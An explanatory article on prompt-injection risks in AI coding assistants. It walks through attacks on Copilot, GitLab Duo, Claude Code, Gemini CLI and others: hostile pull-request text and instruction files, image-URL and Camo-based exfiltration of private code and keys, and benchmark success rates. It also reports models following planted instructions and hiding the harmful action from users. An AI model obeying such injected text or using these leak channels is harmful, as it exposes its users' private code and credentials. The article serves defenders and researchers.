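# Security of AI coding assistants that can read private source code

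## What a coding assistant can read and do, and why text can steer it

An AI coding assistant is a language model built into programming tools. Some are little more than a chat panel beside the code. Others are agents, in which the model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before proposing the next action. Companies use these assistants on private source code, so the assistants must be able to read it. Many can also run commands, search the web and post to the platform that hosts the code. The security problem is that assistants also read text from outsiders, which can change what they do. A stranger without access to a company's private files may therefore be able to get its assistant to open them.

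### Where the code lives

Most software teams keep their code on a hosting platform such as GitHub or GitLab. The code is stored in repositories, each of which holds a project's code, its other files and the history of every change. According to GitHub's *About repositories*, anyone on the internet can read a public repository, while a private one is open only to its owner, the people the owner shares it with and, in an organization, certain members. A company often has both kinds, such as a public repository for a library it gives away and a private one for the product it sells.

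An issue is a post attached to a repository. GitHub's *About issues* suggests using issues for bug reports, ideas and tasks. By default, any GitHub user can open one in a public repository (Imperial College London, *Using GitHub Issues*).

A pull request, which GitLab calls a merge request, proposes a change to the code itself. An outsider typically makes a separate copy of the repository, called a fork, edits it and asks the project to merge the edits. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the request comes with a description, comments, the commits (saved steps of the work), the results of automated checks and a view of the changed files, and the outsider writes much of this material.

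A token is a credential that lets software act on the platform with a set list of permissions. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a personal token can do whatever its owner can do, except what the owner withheld when creating it, and people should guard it like a password. An assistant that reads private code or opens pull requests on the platform uses a credential of this kind, whose permissions vary a lot between set-ups.

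### From finishing lines to opening pull requests

The first preview of Copilot (GitHub, 2021) suggested whole lines or functions as the developer typed, based on the code the developer was working on. A bad suggestion had no effect unless the developer accepted it.

Four years later, the Copilot name also covered a coding agent, which GitHub (2025) put into public preview in May 2025. The agent takes an issue as its assignment and works in a cloud environment that runs on GitHub Actions, the platform's system for automated jobs. There it explores the repository, makes changes, runs the project's tests and pushes the result. A developer can follow the work in the session logs as commits arrive in a draft pull request, and GitHub stressed that existing rules protecting important branches still applied. In September 2025, GitHub opened the agent to every paid subscriber (*Copilot coding agent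 is now generally available*, 2025). By then OpenAI had released Codex CLI, an agent that runs on the developer's own machine.

So software now performs steps that people used to do, and reads far more text along the way. Even the task description may be written by a stranger, as when a developer gives an agent a public bug report to work on.

### One turn of the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows Codex CLI through a small task, in which a developer asks it to add an architecture diagram to the project's README, the file that introduces the project.

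The model acts on the developer's machine only through the harness, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and enforces limits. A tool is an operation the model can request. Codex CLI comes with tools for running shell commands, keeping a plan and searching the web, and developers can add more through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting outside services to a model.

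When the developer's request comes in, the harness builds a list of text items around it. The list starts with general instructions for the model, descriptions of the tools, and a note about the sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a program can use. (In Codex the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool; MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.) The harness then adds any standing instructions from the developer, the name of the current folder, and finally the request for a diagram. Each item in this initial list has one of four roles: system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority. A server turns the list into one prompt and runs the model on it.

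The model first responds with a request to run a command that prints the README, rather than with a diagram. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the list, and sends the whole list to the model again. The model now has the README's contents in its input and can request another tool. It may do this hundreds of times. The turn ends when the model writes a message to the developer instead of requesting a tool.

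Bolin, who works on Codex at OpenAI, points out that each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, which lets the server reuse its earlier computation. This also matters for security, because whatever the model has read normally stays in its input for the rest of the conversation. A sentence from a file it opened at the second step is still there at the fortieth, when the model may be deciding what to post in public. In very long conversations, the harness replaces the input with a shorter list. But that list is meant to preserve the agent's understanding of what has happened so far, so there is no particular reason to expect it to leave out a hostile sentence.

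### Why instructions in a file can work

An attacker could have written part of that README. The harness handles the file's contents as the result of a command, but the model receives them as text in the same input as the developer's request. Prompt injection happens when the model follows instructions in untrusted input as if they came from its user or operator. Untrusted input includes any text that someone else could have written.

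Simon Willison, a software developer who popularized the term "prompt injection" in 2022, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language. He argues that they cannot reliably tell which instructions matter by where they came from, because all the text is "glued together" before it reaches the model.

Engineers have solved similar problems before. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares prompt injection to an attack on the old telephone network, where callers could whistle control signals down the line because voices and commands shared one channel. In the 1980s the SS7 standard moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending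 the user's text in a way that the database can never interpret as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C thinks it would be a mistake to wait for a cure like the one for SQL injection. That cure can enforce a distinction between commands and data because a database engine treats them differently. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and has no separate place to put the data.

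The items in Codex's prompt carry role labels, and the README's contents come back marked as the output of a tool. These labels help, but they don't separate instructions from data the way a parameterised query does, because each label is just one more input to the model's prediction. Developers can train a model to give more weight to some labels than to others, and David C lists such training among the techniques people are trying, along with marking out the data more clearly. In his view, these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none, so they make attacks harder without ruling them out. Willison makes the same point from the user's side. Models do not behave identically every time, and a malicious instruction can be phrased in endless ways, so he considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security.

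This argument is about how models work and doesn't show how often attacks succeed. A well-trained model may ignore nearly all the hostile text it reads, and David C writes only that prompt injection *may* never be fully mitigated. But for now, nobody can promise that a given model will ignore a given sentence, so the rest of the system has to allow for the case where it doesn't.

Willison finds that confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking leads developers to dismiss the whole issue. In jailbreaking, the person using a model tricks it into saying something its maker forbids, and the main harm is embarrassment to the maker. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the victim can be the user whose files the assistant can open.

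### The confused deputy and least privilege

Computer security had a name for this kind of trickery long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Tymshare let the compiler write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but the company's billing file was in the same directory. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

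The customer had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the customer's behalf. Hardy explains that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and its caller's, and had no way to specify which one to use. He adds that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody granted the extra permission.

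Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and authorizes its use. The customer would have had to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and had none for the billing records. This is harder to arrange with a coding assistant. The tool request in Bolin's example contains the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. No field records whose text led the model to make the request, and the model could not reliably fill one in. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that an ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, but that with a language model designers can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the damage it does.

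Hostile plugins and extensions are a different failure because the attacker controls the tool itself and doesn't need to confuse it. Hardy calls such Trojan horses the "companion problem."

The main way to reduce the damage is least privilege, one of eight design principles for protecting information in computers that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in a 1975 paper (pages reproduced in Levchenko 2017, *Principles*). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to check when somebody misuses a privilege.

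Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that this calls for a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. The agent loop lacks one, because the platform can establish that a request came with the developer's token but not that the developer wanted it.

Least privilege, which means giving an assistant only the access its job requires, limits what an attacker can achieve by steering the model with text, but it doesn't prevent the steering. David C suggests estimating that limit pessimistically, by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the assistant can call. Least privilege is harder to apply to a coding assistant than to a compiler, whose job stays the same and whose access needs can be worked out once. The assistant may fix a typo in the morning and trace a bug across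 six repositories in the afternoon, and a developer who doesn't want to reconfigure it each time will tend to grant enough access for the larger task.

### The lethal trifecta, and a stranger's pull request

Willison's June 2025 essay turned these ideas into a test that users can apply to their own set-up. An assistant is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted input and some way to communicate outward, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. The third element is easy to underestimate because any exfiltration channel is enough, meaning any route by which data the assistant has read can reach an outsider. Willison's examples include loading an image from a web address and showing the user a link to click.

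Willison's example is GitHub's own MCP server, a set of tools that connects a model to the platform. That server alone could read public issues, which an attacker might have written. It could also read private repositories and create pull requests that exposed their contents. He reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all the attacks of this type that he had collected against their own products, usually by blocking the way data could get out. He is more pessimistic about users who combine tools from different makers, because then no single vendor can block it.

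The trifecta covers only the risk of data theft. Hardy's customer destroyed the billing records without stealing anything, and an assistant that cannot send data out could likewise damage anything it has permission to change.

For example, a company may have a public library and several private repositories. A stranger opens a pull request on the library, and a developer at the company asks an assistant to review it. The assistant uses the developer's own token, which gives it access to everything the developer can see.

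The harness assembles the prompt, and the model requests the pull request. It receives the description, the commits and the changed files, nearly all written by the stranger. In one passage, perhaps in a code comment, the stranger instructs the reviewing model to read a file in one of the private repositories and include the contents in its review. If the model follows the instruction, it requests the file. The platform checks the token, which is valid, and returns the file, which is added to the text the model has already received. The model then includes the contents in its review, and the harness posts the review on the public pull request, where the stranger can read it.

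The platform granted only requests that the token allowed, and the developer might have made any of them on another day, so no one broke into anything. The stranger could not have opened the private file, but the assistant could, which is the same problem that Hardy described with his compiler.

The developer cannot remove the untrusted input here, because reading it is the task, but could remove either of the other two elements. A token that covers only the public library would leave the assistant with no private repository to open, although it might still be able to reach passwords or keys stored on the machine where it runs. Alternatively, the assistant could show its review to the developer and have no means of posting or sending anything itself. Either change would prevent this theft, even if the model followed the stranger's text exactly. The stranger might still get a flattering review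 of a bad change, so the developer would have reason to read the code as well. The narrow token would also stop the assistant from checking the change against the private product that depends on the library, and that check may have been why the developer asked for its opinion.

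## How untrusted text reaches the model

The stranger in that example put the instruction in a code comment, but a bug report or a web page would have served just as well. Most of the text an assistant reads is open to somebody outside the company. The routes differ in who can write there and in whether a person would notice anything odd. For a public repository with GitHub's default settings, they look roughly like this:

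| Text the assistant reads | Who can write it | Would a person see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Issues, and comments on issues or pull requests | Any user of the platform, unless the owner restricts this | Mostly, but the web page does not display hidden comments |
| Pull request titles and descriptions | Whoever opens the pull request | Mostly, apart from hidden comments |
| Commit messages | Whoever made the commit, including an outsider working in a fork | Only someone who opens the list of commits |
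| Source code and file names | Contributors, and the authors of any library the project uses | A careful reviewer would see them in a proposed change, but few people read a library's code |
| README files | Contributors, or strangers if the developer downloaded the project | Mostly, apart from hidden comments |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | Rarely, because the developer usually reads only the assistant's answer |
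| Results from external tools | Whoever runs the tool, and whoever wrote the data it returns | Only in the session log |
| Descriptions of external tools | Whoever runs the tool | Rarely |
| Instruction files | The owner, anyone who proposes a change to one, and the authors of shared collections | Yes, unless the writer used invisible characters |

The formatting language that GitHub uses for posts allows hidden comments, which don't appear on the web page but do reach an assistant that receives the raw text. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) mentions an April 2026 report in which the researcher A. Guan used hidden comments, pull request titles and issue text against automated agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. It also cites 2025 work in which Z. Karliner hid instructions in the rule files of Cursor (an AI code editor) and Copilot, using characters that a human reviewer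 cannot see.

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects cases that cover much of the table. Windsurf, another code editor, copied file names into the prompt, so a file with a hostile name could lead the assistant to leak data without any action from the developer. In versions of Cursor before 2.0, a web page with hidden instructions could get the assistant to run commands on the developer's machine without approval. In Copilot, instructions in source files could lead the assistant to change the editor's settings so that terminal commands no longer needed approval.

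Some of the listed cases are not prompt injection. A flaw in Claude Code let a project's configuration file run code before the developer saw the dialog asking whether to trust the project, so the attack did not depend on influencing the model.

The model reads each external tool's description as well as its results, so untrusted text can enter through either. In *tool poisoning*, the attacker hides instructions in the description. The tool's own code can be harmless, since the description only has to get the model to misuse another tool, such as one that reads files. This attack falls between Hardy's confused deputy and his Trojan horse, because the attacker controls one tool and uses it to trick the model into misusing the others. An attacker can also change the description after the developer has approved the tool.

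*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compares seven products on this kind of attack and rates the risk as low to medium for Claude Code, medium for Gemini CLI, medium to high for Cursor and high for Cline. These ratings are judgments based on published reports and on factors such as whether the product asks before acting, and they will soon be out of date. Asking for approval is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because developers who face a long queue of edits tend to click "approve all".

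### Why instruction files are different

An instruction file gives the assistant standing guidance about a project, such as how to run the tests or which code style the team prefers. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md, Codex for AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI for GEMINI.md. The harness loads the file before the model starts on the task and presents it as guidance from the project's owner. Anthropic's workflow for GitHub also instructs the model to always read and follow it.

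Loading CLAUDE.md automatically works well as long as the repository's owner wrote the file. But when an automated assistant reviews a pull request, the job usually begins by copying the repository to a fresh machine as it would look with the proposed change merged in. If a stranger's pull request adds a CLAUDE.md, the harness loads it like any other, so the assistant reviews the stranger's code with instructions the stranger wrote, before anyone has accepted the change.

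The model cannot tell whether the repository owner or an attacker wrote the instruction file. A pull request description reaches the model as material to review, and vendors have worked to make models wary of instructions there. Isbarov and colleagues explain that the model itself refuses instructions in a description, whereas the harness treats the instruction file as authoritative. A model that gets better at refusing hostile descriptions therefore still receives the file as the owner's instructions.

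Instruction files tell the assistant a team's conventions, so they would be of little use if the assistant were free to ignore them. A harness could instead ignore only the instruction files that come from an unmerged change, since the platform records where each file came from. But it is hard to know which files to ignore, because Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from files in the repository, and Anthropic's workflow supports custom tools defined in code. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these as routes for an attack, but they expect the list of such files and tools to grow with each release.

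Developers also bring in instruction files on purpose, by copying rule files from public collections or downloading *skills*, which are files of instructions for particular tasks. A scan by the security company Snyk, cited by Liu and colleagues, found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 shared skills. Publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

### Attacks on real workflows

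Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to compare these entry points. It attacks real GitHub workflows, the files that define a project's automated jobs, because details of how GitHub works can determine whether an attack succeeds. Each run creates a temporary public repository with an agent's workflow, source code and credentials. It then opens a pull request or issue that contains the attack, and GitHub runs the job as it would for any project. Afterwards, GitInject checks the state of the repository, for example whether a credential has appeared in a public comment, and deletes everything.

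The attacker in these tests can open issues and pull requests but cannot change the main branch or read the project's secrets. No maintainer approves the run. The team tried eleven attack scenarios on agents from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the open-source project Cline), with five runs for each attack-model pair. They used the published GitHub workflows unchanged except for Google's, which they switched to a trigger that gives outsiders' pull requests access to the repository's secrets. Google documents this trigger as an option, with a security warning, so the Gemini results apply to projects that have chosen it.

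Where an attack aimed at a misleading review instead of a leak, another model judged the outcome and the researchers checked every verdict themselves. The counts below are attacks that succeeded out of attacks tried:

| Model | Pull request or issue text | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
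| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

For Claude and Gemini, two of the four text attacks came through pull request descriptions and two through issues. OpenAI's workflow doesn't handle issues, so the GPT models received only the two in pull request descriptions. One instruction-file attack was meant to publish a credential, and the other was meant to make the reviewer overlook a security flaw. Each attack had the same result in all five runs.

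Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored everything the stranger wrote in pull request descriptions and issues but obeyed the stranger's CLAUDE.md both times. When the team put identical instructions in the file and in the pull request description, they worked only from the file in ten of fourteen comparisons. For example, all three Gemini models refused to hand over Google's API key when the request was in the description but complied when it was in GEMINI.md.

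Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds of attack. Their harnesses had loaded the same hostile file with the same endorsement, so the models could not have detected that a stranger wrote it. They may have refused because of the requests themselves, which an honest owner would have little reason to make. Isbarov and colleagues could not say whether capability, training or the wording of the system prompt made the difference. Using the best model available did not guarantee resistance, because both attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini they tested.

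The table leaves out an attack that uses a very long pull request description to keep the agent busy and run up the owner's bill. It worked even on Opus 4.7, as well as on GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, perhaps because the agent only has to keep working. The table also leaves out Cline, whose workflow let anyone start the agent by mentioning it in a comment. When run with the older GPT-4o mini, Cline followed instructions in an issue and listed the owner's private repositories in a public reply.

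With only five runs, the team's 95% Wilson intervals are wide. No successes in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%, and five successes with a rate as low as 57%. An attack that worked 43% of the time would still fail in all five runs about one time in seventeen. The zeros in the table therefore mean that these particular attacks didn't work under these conditions, but they don't show that the chance of success is close to zero.

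The difference between the two entry points seems more reliable than any single figure. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, another model wrote ten paraphrases of each of two attacks. Every paraphrase worked from the instruction file, and none worked from the pull request description.

Isbarov and colleagues also tried the same two attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a platform best known for sharing AI models, using workflows they wrote around Claude Code. The instruction file attack worked in all five runs on each of the three platforms. The pull request description attack failed every time on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face it stole the token in all five runs and manipulated the review in one. They suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the user's text from the operator's configuration as the others do, but they didn't inspect the agent to check. They didn't test GitLab's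 own assistant, Duo.

Text that was harmless on two platforms was enough to steal a credential on a third, so the resistance shown in the table depends partly on the software around each model. That resistance may also have changed since the tests, because the team reported the attacks to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing them, and any of the companies may have responded.

### Rule files in a developer's editor

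In GitInject, the agent runs unattended. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer who is working in an editor and has adopted a rule file from a public collection without reading it closely. The test framework, AIShellJack, has 314 attack texts covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do once they are inside a system. The researchers planted each text in a rule file, asked the assistant to refactor a small project according to the rules, and logged the commands it ran.

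They tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in version 1.102 of the editor Visual Studio Code, both from mid-2025. With Cursor choosing the model automatically, between 67% and 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On the TypeScript project, where they compared the two editors, the rates were:

| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
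| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Of the two named models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the more vulnerable in Cursor but the less vulnerable in Copilot, so any single ranking of the models would be wrong for one of the editors.

These rates are much higher than anything in the competition described below, partly because of the set-up. Both editors ran commands without asking, which many developers allow, but this removes an obvious chance to stop the attack. Each test ran only once. An attack counted as successful if the assistant ran part of the intended command, although a manual check of a sample found that about 90% of the successes carried out the whole action. The request also pointed the assistant to the poisoned file, but this didn't matter much. In a smaller test on Cursor, the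 attacks did at least as well when the developer never mentioned the rules or asked for something else.

How the attacker framed the instruction mattered far more. Some versions of the same attack succeeded in nearly every test, while others succeeded in none or one of 20. A single failed attack is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is safe.

Liu and colleagues repeated the 41% to 84% range in their 2026 article, but the figures describe mid-2025 software. They show what happened when an editor treated a file as fully trusted and the model had little training to do otherwise, so they are a poor guide to the rate a developer would face today.

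### How often models give in

The broadest comparison of models comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Of the 41 scenarios, 15 were about coding, with the attacker's text in places such as code comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions.

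An attempt counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid this from the user in its final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all the models, coding attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for attacks on agents using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, which drew on real transcripts, may look more like the examples in the models' safety training.

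The paper describes its attack success rates as an upper bound, because the attackers could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. A stranger writing a pull request would usually have to guess. However, the rates count only attacks that stayed hidden. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in about 1% to 3% of attempts, but many of those didn't count because the model's answer revealed the attack. Someone stealing source code may not care whether the developer finds out a minute later.

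The success rate per attempt also doesn't show how much an attacker gains by trying again. Participants kept succeeding against each model at a roughly steady pace throughout the competition. By the end, they had beaten Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, although only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded.

A different Gray Swan test measured how retrying affects an attack's success. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (November 2025), a strong attack got through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% of the time within ten and 63% within a hundred. If attempts were independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and more than 99% of the time within a hundred. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that some targets resist repeated attempts while others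 fall early.

Newer models resist these attacks better. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most robust model to date on the external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) quotes the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, which reports that attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts at each scenario. If 0.41% is the rate for a single attempt, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed is 56%, though the Opus 4.5 results suggest that the real figure would be lower.

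The progress isn't perfectly even. In the same June card, Anthropic placed Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding tests. If Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8, the preview must have done better still.

Vendors' figures are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests and decides what to publish. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no figures on how the model's defences weakened under repeated attack, whereas an outside evaluation had found a steep decline. That evaluation tested jailbreaking, not prompt injection. The competition tested several vendors' models under the same rules, but those models date from 2025.

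### Better models and patient attackers

On a hopeful reading, models are quickly becoming more resistant to attack. Every attack in GitInject's table worked on GPT-4o mini, only those using instruction files worked on GPT-5, and none worked on GPT-5.4. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. If the trend continues, ordinary attacks will nearly always fail.

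From an attacker's position, the useful number is the chance that at least one attempt works, because opening an issue is free and one success may be enough to take a credential or a private file. With repeated attempts, that chance can stay high even when the success rate per attempt is small.

The risk depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If an assistant replies automatically to every new issue, strangers can keep trying until somebody notices or the platform slows them down. An attacker may get only one attempt when a developer occasionally asks for help with a particular pull request.

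However, attackers can make most of their failed attempts in private. Anyone can buy access to the same commercial models and read a public project's workflow. Isbarov and colleagues rebuilt a workflow's prompt on their own machine, tested each attack text against the model in a few seconds, and needed the live system only to confirm the one that worked. In the competition, attacks that had succeeded once against a Claude or GPT model worked at least half the time when rerun on the same model.

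The second interpretation is the safer basis for a company deciding what to let an assistant read. Better models help because they defeat crude attacks and make effective ones harder to find. But an attacker who has practiced elsewhere may need only one attempt on the company's repository, and the company would see none of the earlier failures.

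## How private code leaves through the assistant's own answers

A company worried about that one successful attempt might make the assistant read-only. Its developers would keep a chat panel that explains code and summarizes pull requests, but the assistant could not run commands, post comments or open web pages. Often this doesn't remove the third element of Willison's lethal trifecta, a way to send data out, because the browser that displays the assistant's answers can contact other servers.

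Most chat panels accept answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. The panel converts the Markdown into HTML, the code behind web pages. HTML identifies an image by its address, and the browser fetches the image from that address as soon as it displays the page, without asking the user. The server receives the full address, including any extra text attached to it.

A theft through a chat panel can therefore go like this:

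1. The attacker puts an instruction where the assistant will read it, such as a public pull request.
2. A developer asks the assistant an ordinary question about that pull request.
3. The model follows the instruction and fetches something private that the developer has permission to see.
4. The model writes an answer that includes an image. The image's address points to the attacker's server and has the private text attached.
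5. The browser tries to load the image, and the attacker reads the private text in the server's log.

The assistant has only read some text and written a reply. The picture in that reply can be a single transparent dot, so the developer sees a normal answer. A link can carry data out the same way, but only if the developer clicks it. Because the request comes from the developer's browser, a firewall around the machine that runs the assistant would not stop it.

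### The Copilot Chat leak of 2024

*GitHub Copilot Chat*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a simple leak in the Copilot Chat extension for Visual Studio Code, which then ran on GPT-4. When a developer asked the extension to explain a source file containing a hidden instruction, its answer included an image whose address contained details from earlier in the conversation. Only the chat history leaked, so the damage depended on what the developer had been discussing.

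GitHub received the report in February 2024, replied in March that it was already tracking the bug, and confirmed a fix on 12 June. According to the blog post, the extension had apparently stopped displaying images, but Willison (2024), in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, described the fix as a block on images from untrusted domains. He listed ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google's NotebookLM as earlier products with the same flaw, so developers of chat assistants had good reason to know about it by then.

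### GitLab Duo

Eight months later, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security reported a more serious version to GitLab, affecting its built-in assistant, Duo, which ran on Anthropic's Claude. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published on 22 May 2025, describes the whole attack.

The researchers first put instructions in merge request descriptions and comments, commit messages, issue descriptions and comments, and source code. Duo responded to instructions in all of these places. To give helpful answers, it read everything on the page the user was asking about, so anyone who could write on that page could try to steer it. The researchers also found ways to make the instructions invisible to people reading the page.

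Duo had the same access as the user asking, so it could read any merge request they had permission to see, even one they didn't have open. An instruction hidden in a public project could name a merge request in a private project, and Duo would fetch it on the user's behalf. GitLab's merge request addresses follow a simple pattern, which makes them easier to guess. But Mayraz was attacking his own private project and knew its name, which a stranger would have had to find out or guess.

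The attacker still needed a way to get the code out. Duo's answers appeared line by line as the model wrote them, so the page had to format each line before the rest arrived. It could not always tell whether a line belonged to a block of sample code, which it should display as plain text. Mayraz found that when HTML arrived at such a moment, the page rendered it instead of showing it as text.

As a further safeguard, GitLab passed the answer through DOMPurify, a widely used library that removes dangerous HTML. DOMPurify is good at stopping an attacker's scripts, but by default it leaves in images, forms and links, and an image was enough to leak private code.

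In the demonstration, the victim asked Duo a standard question about a file in a public project. Duo fetched the code changes from the private merge request and wrote them into an image address, and the victim's browser sent them to the researchers' server. Legit Security writes that the same method could have reached confidential issues, where teams discuss unannounced security flaws. Such an issue could be more useful to an attacker than the code, since it may explain how to break into a product that many people use.

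GitLab stopped the chat panel from displaying elements, such as images and forms, that point outside gitlab.com. The attack no longer worked by the time Legit Security published its post.

### CamoLeak in GitHub Copilot Chat

In June 2025, Mayraz found a similar flaw in the Copilot Chat built into GitHub and rated it 9.6 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains how he got past a much stronger barrier.

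Mayraz put an instruction for Copilot in a pull request description as a hidden comment, a feature that GitHub documents. The repository's owner received the usual notification, but without the hidden text. The instruction affected any user who visited the page and asked Copilot about the pull request. Copilot had that user's permissions, so it could open the user's private repositories.

GitHub's protections should have blocked this kind of leak. A content security policy on its pages restricts the browser to loading images from GitHub's own domains. Outside images go through Camo, GitHub's image proxy, which fetches them for the browser. When someone posts an outside image, GitHub rewrites its address to go through Camo and adds a cryptographic signature, and Camo rejects any address without a valid one. If a model made up a new address with private text attached, that address would have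 no signature.

Mayraz had GitHub sign a set of addresses in advance, one for each letter and symbol, all leading to his own server, and he included the set in the hidden instruction. Copilot then spelled out the private text as a row of invisible images, and his server could reconstruct the text from the order of the requests. Camo worked as designed, since GitHub had signed every address. The signatures stopped anyone from writing data into an address, but not from encoding it in the choice of addresses.

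The method suits short secrets because it needs one picture per character. A forty-character key takes forty pictures, while a long source file would take tens of thousands. Mayraz used the method to steal the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from an issue in a private project. He also had Copilot search the victim's code for an Amazon cloud key and leak what it found.

GitHub told him on 14 August 2025 that it had fixed the problem. According to Legit Security, it did this by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports a narrower change, in which GitHub said it had banned the use of Camo to leak sensitive user information. Both could be true, since a chat that shows no images cannot use Camo.

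The attack became public on 8 October. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes it as harm that had already happened. That seems too strong, because Legit Security describes only its own tests, and the private repository it names is its own. Neither the Duo post nor the CamoLeak post reports a theft by a real attacker.

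### What the fixes left in place

Each fix closed an exfiltration channel. Blocking an image doesn't make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions or limit what it can read. An attacker who can still get instructions to the model needs only another channel, and researchers have kept finding new ones.

The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes an attack that didn't use an image. A codespace is a development machine in the cloud. When a developer opened one from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's description as its prompt, including any hidden text. Orca Security showed that a hidden instruction could make Copilot read a file containing a privileged token and leak the token through a reference to a remote file that defines the format of a data document. Copilot could also bring a stranger's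 pull request into the codespace. Microsoft has patched the flaw.

GitLab's approach of allowing only trusted domains can fail if one of them offers a service that fetches content from elsewhere, as Camo does. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes the same problem in Microsoft's assistant for email and office documents. As with Duo, an image became active while the answer was still streaming. The image's address led to Bing, which the page trusted, and Bing's image search then contacted the attacker's server. The victim had to click a crafted link to start the attack, and Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. GitLab's fix works as long as nothing under gitlab.com forwards requests to outside servers.

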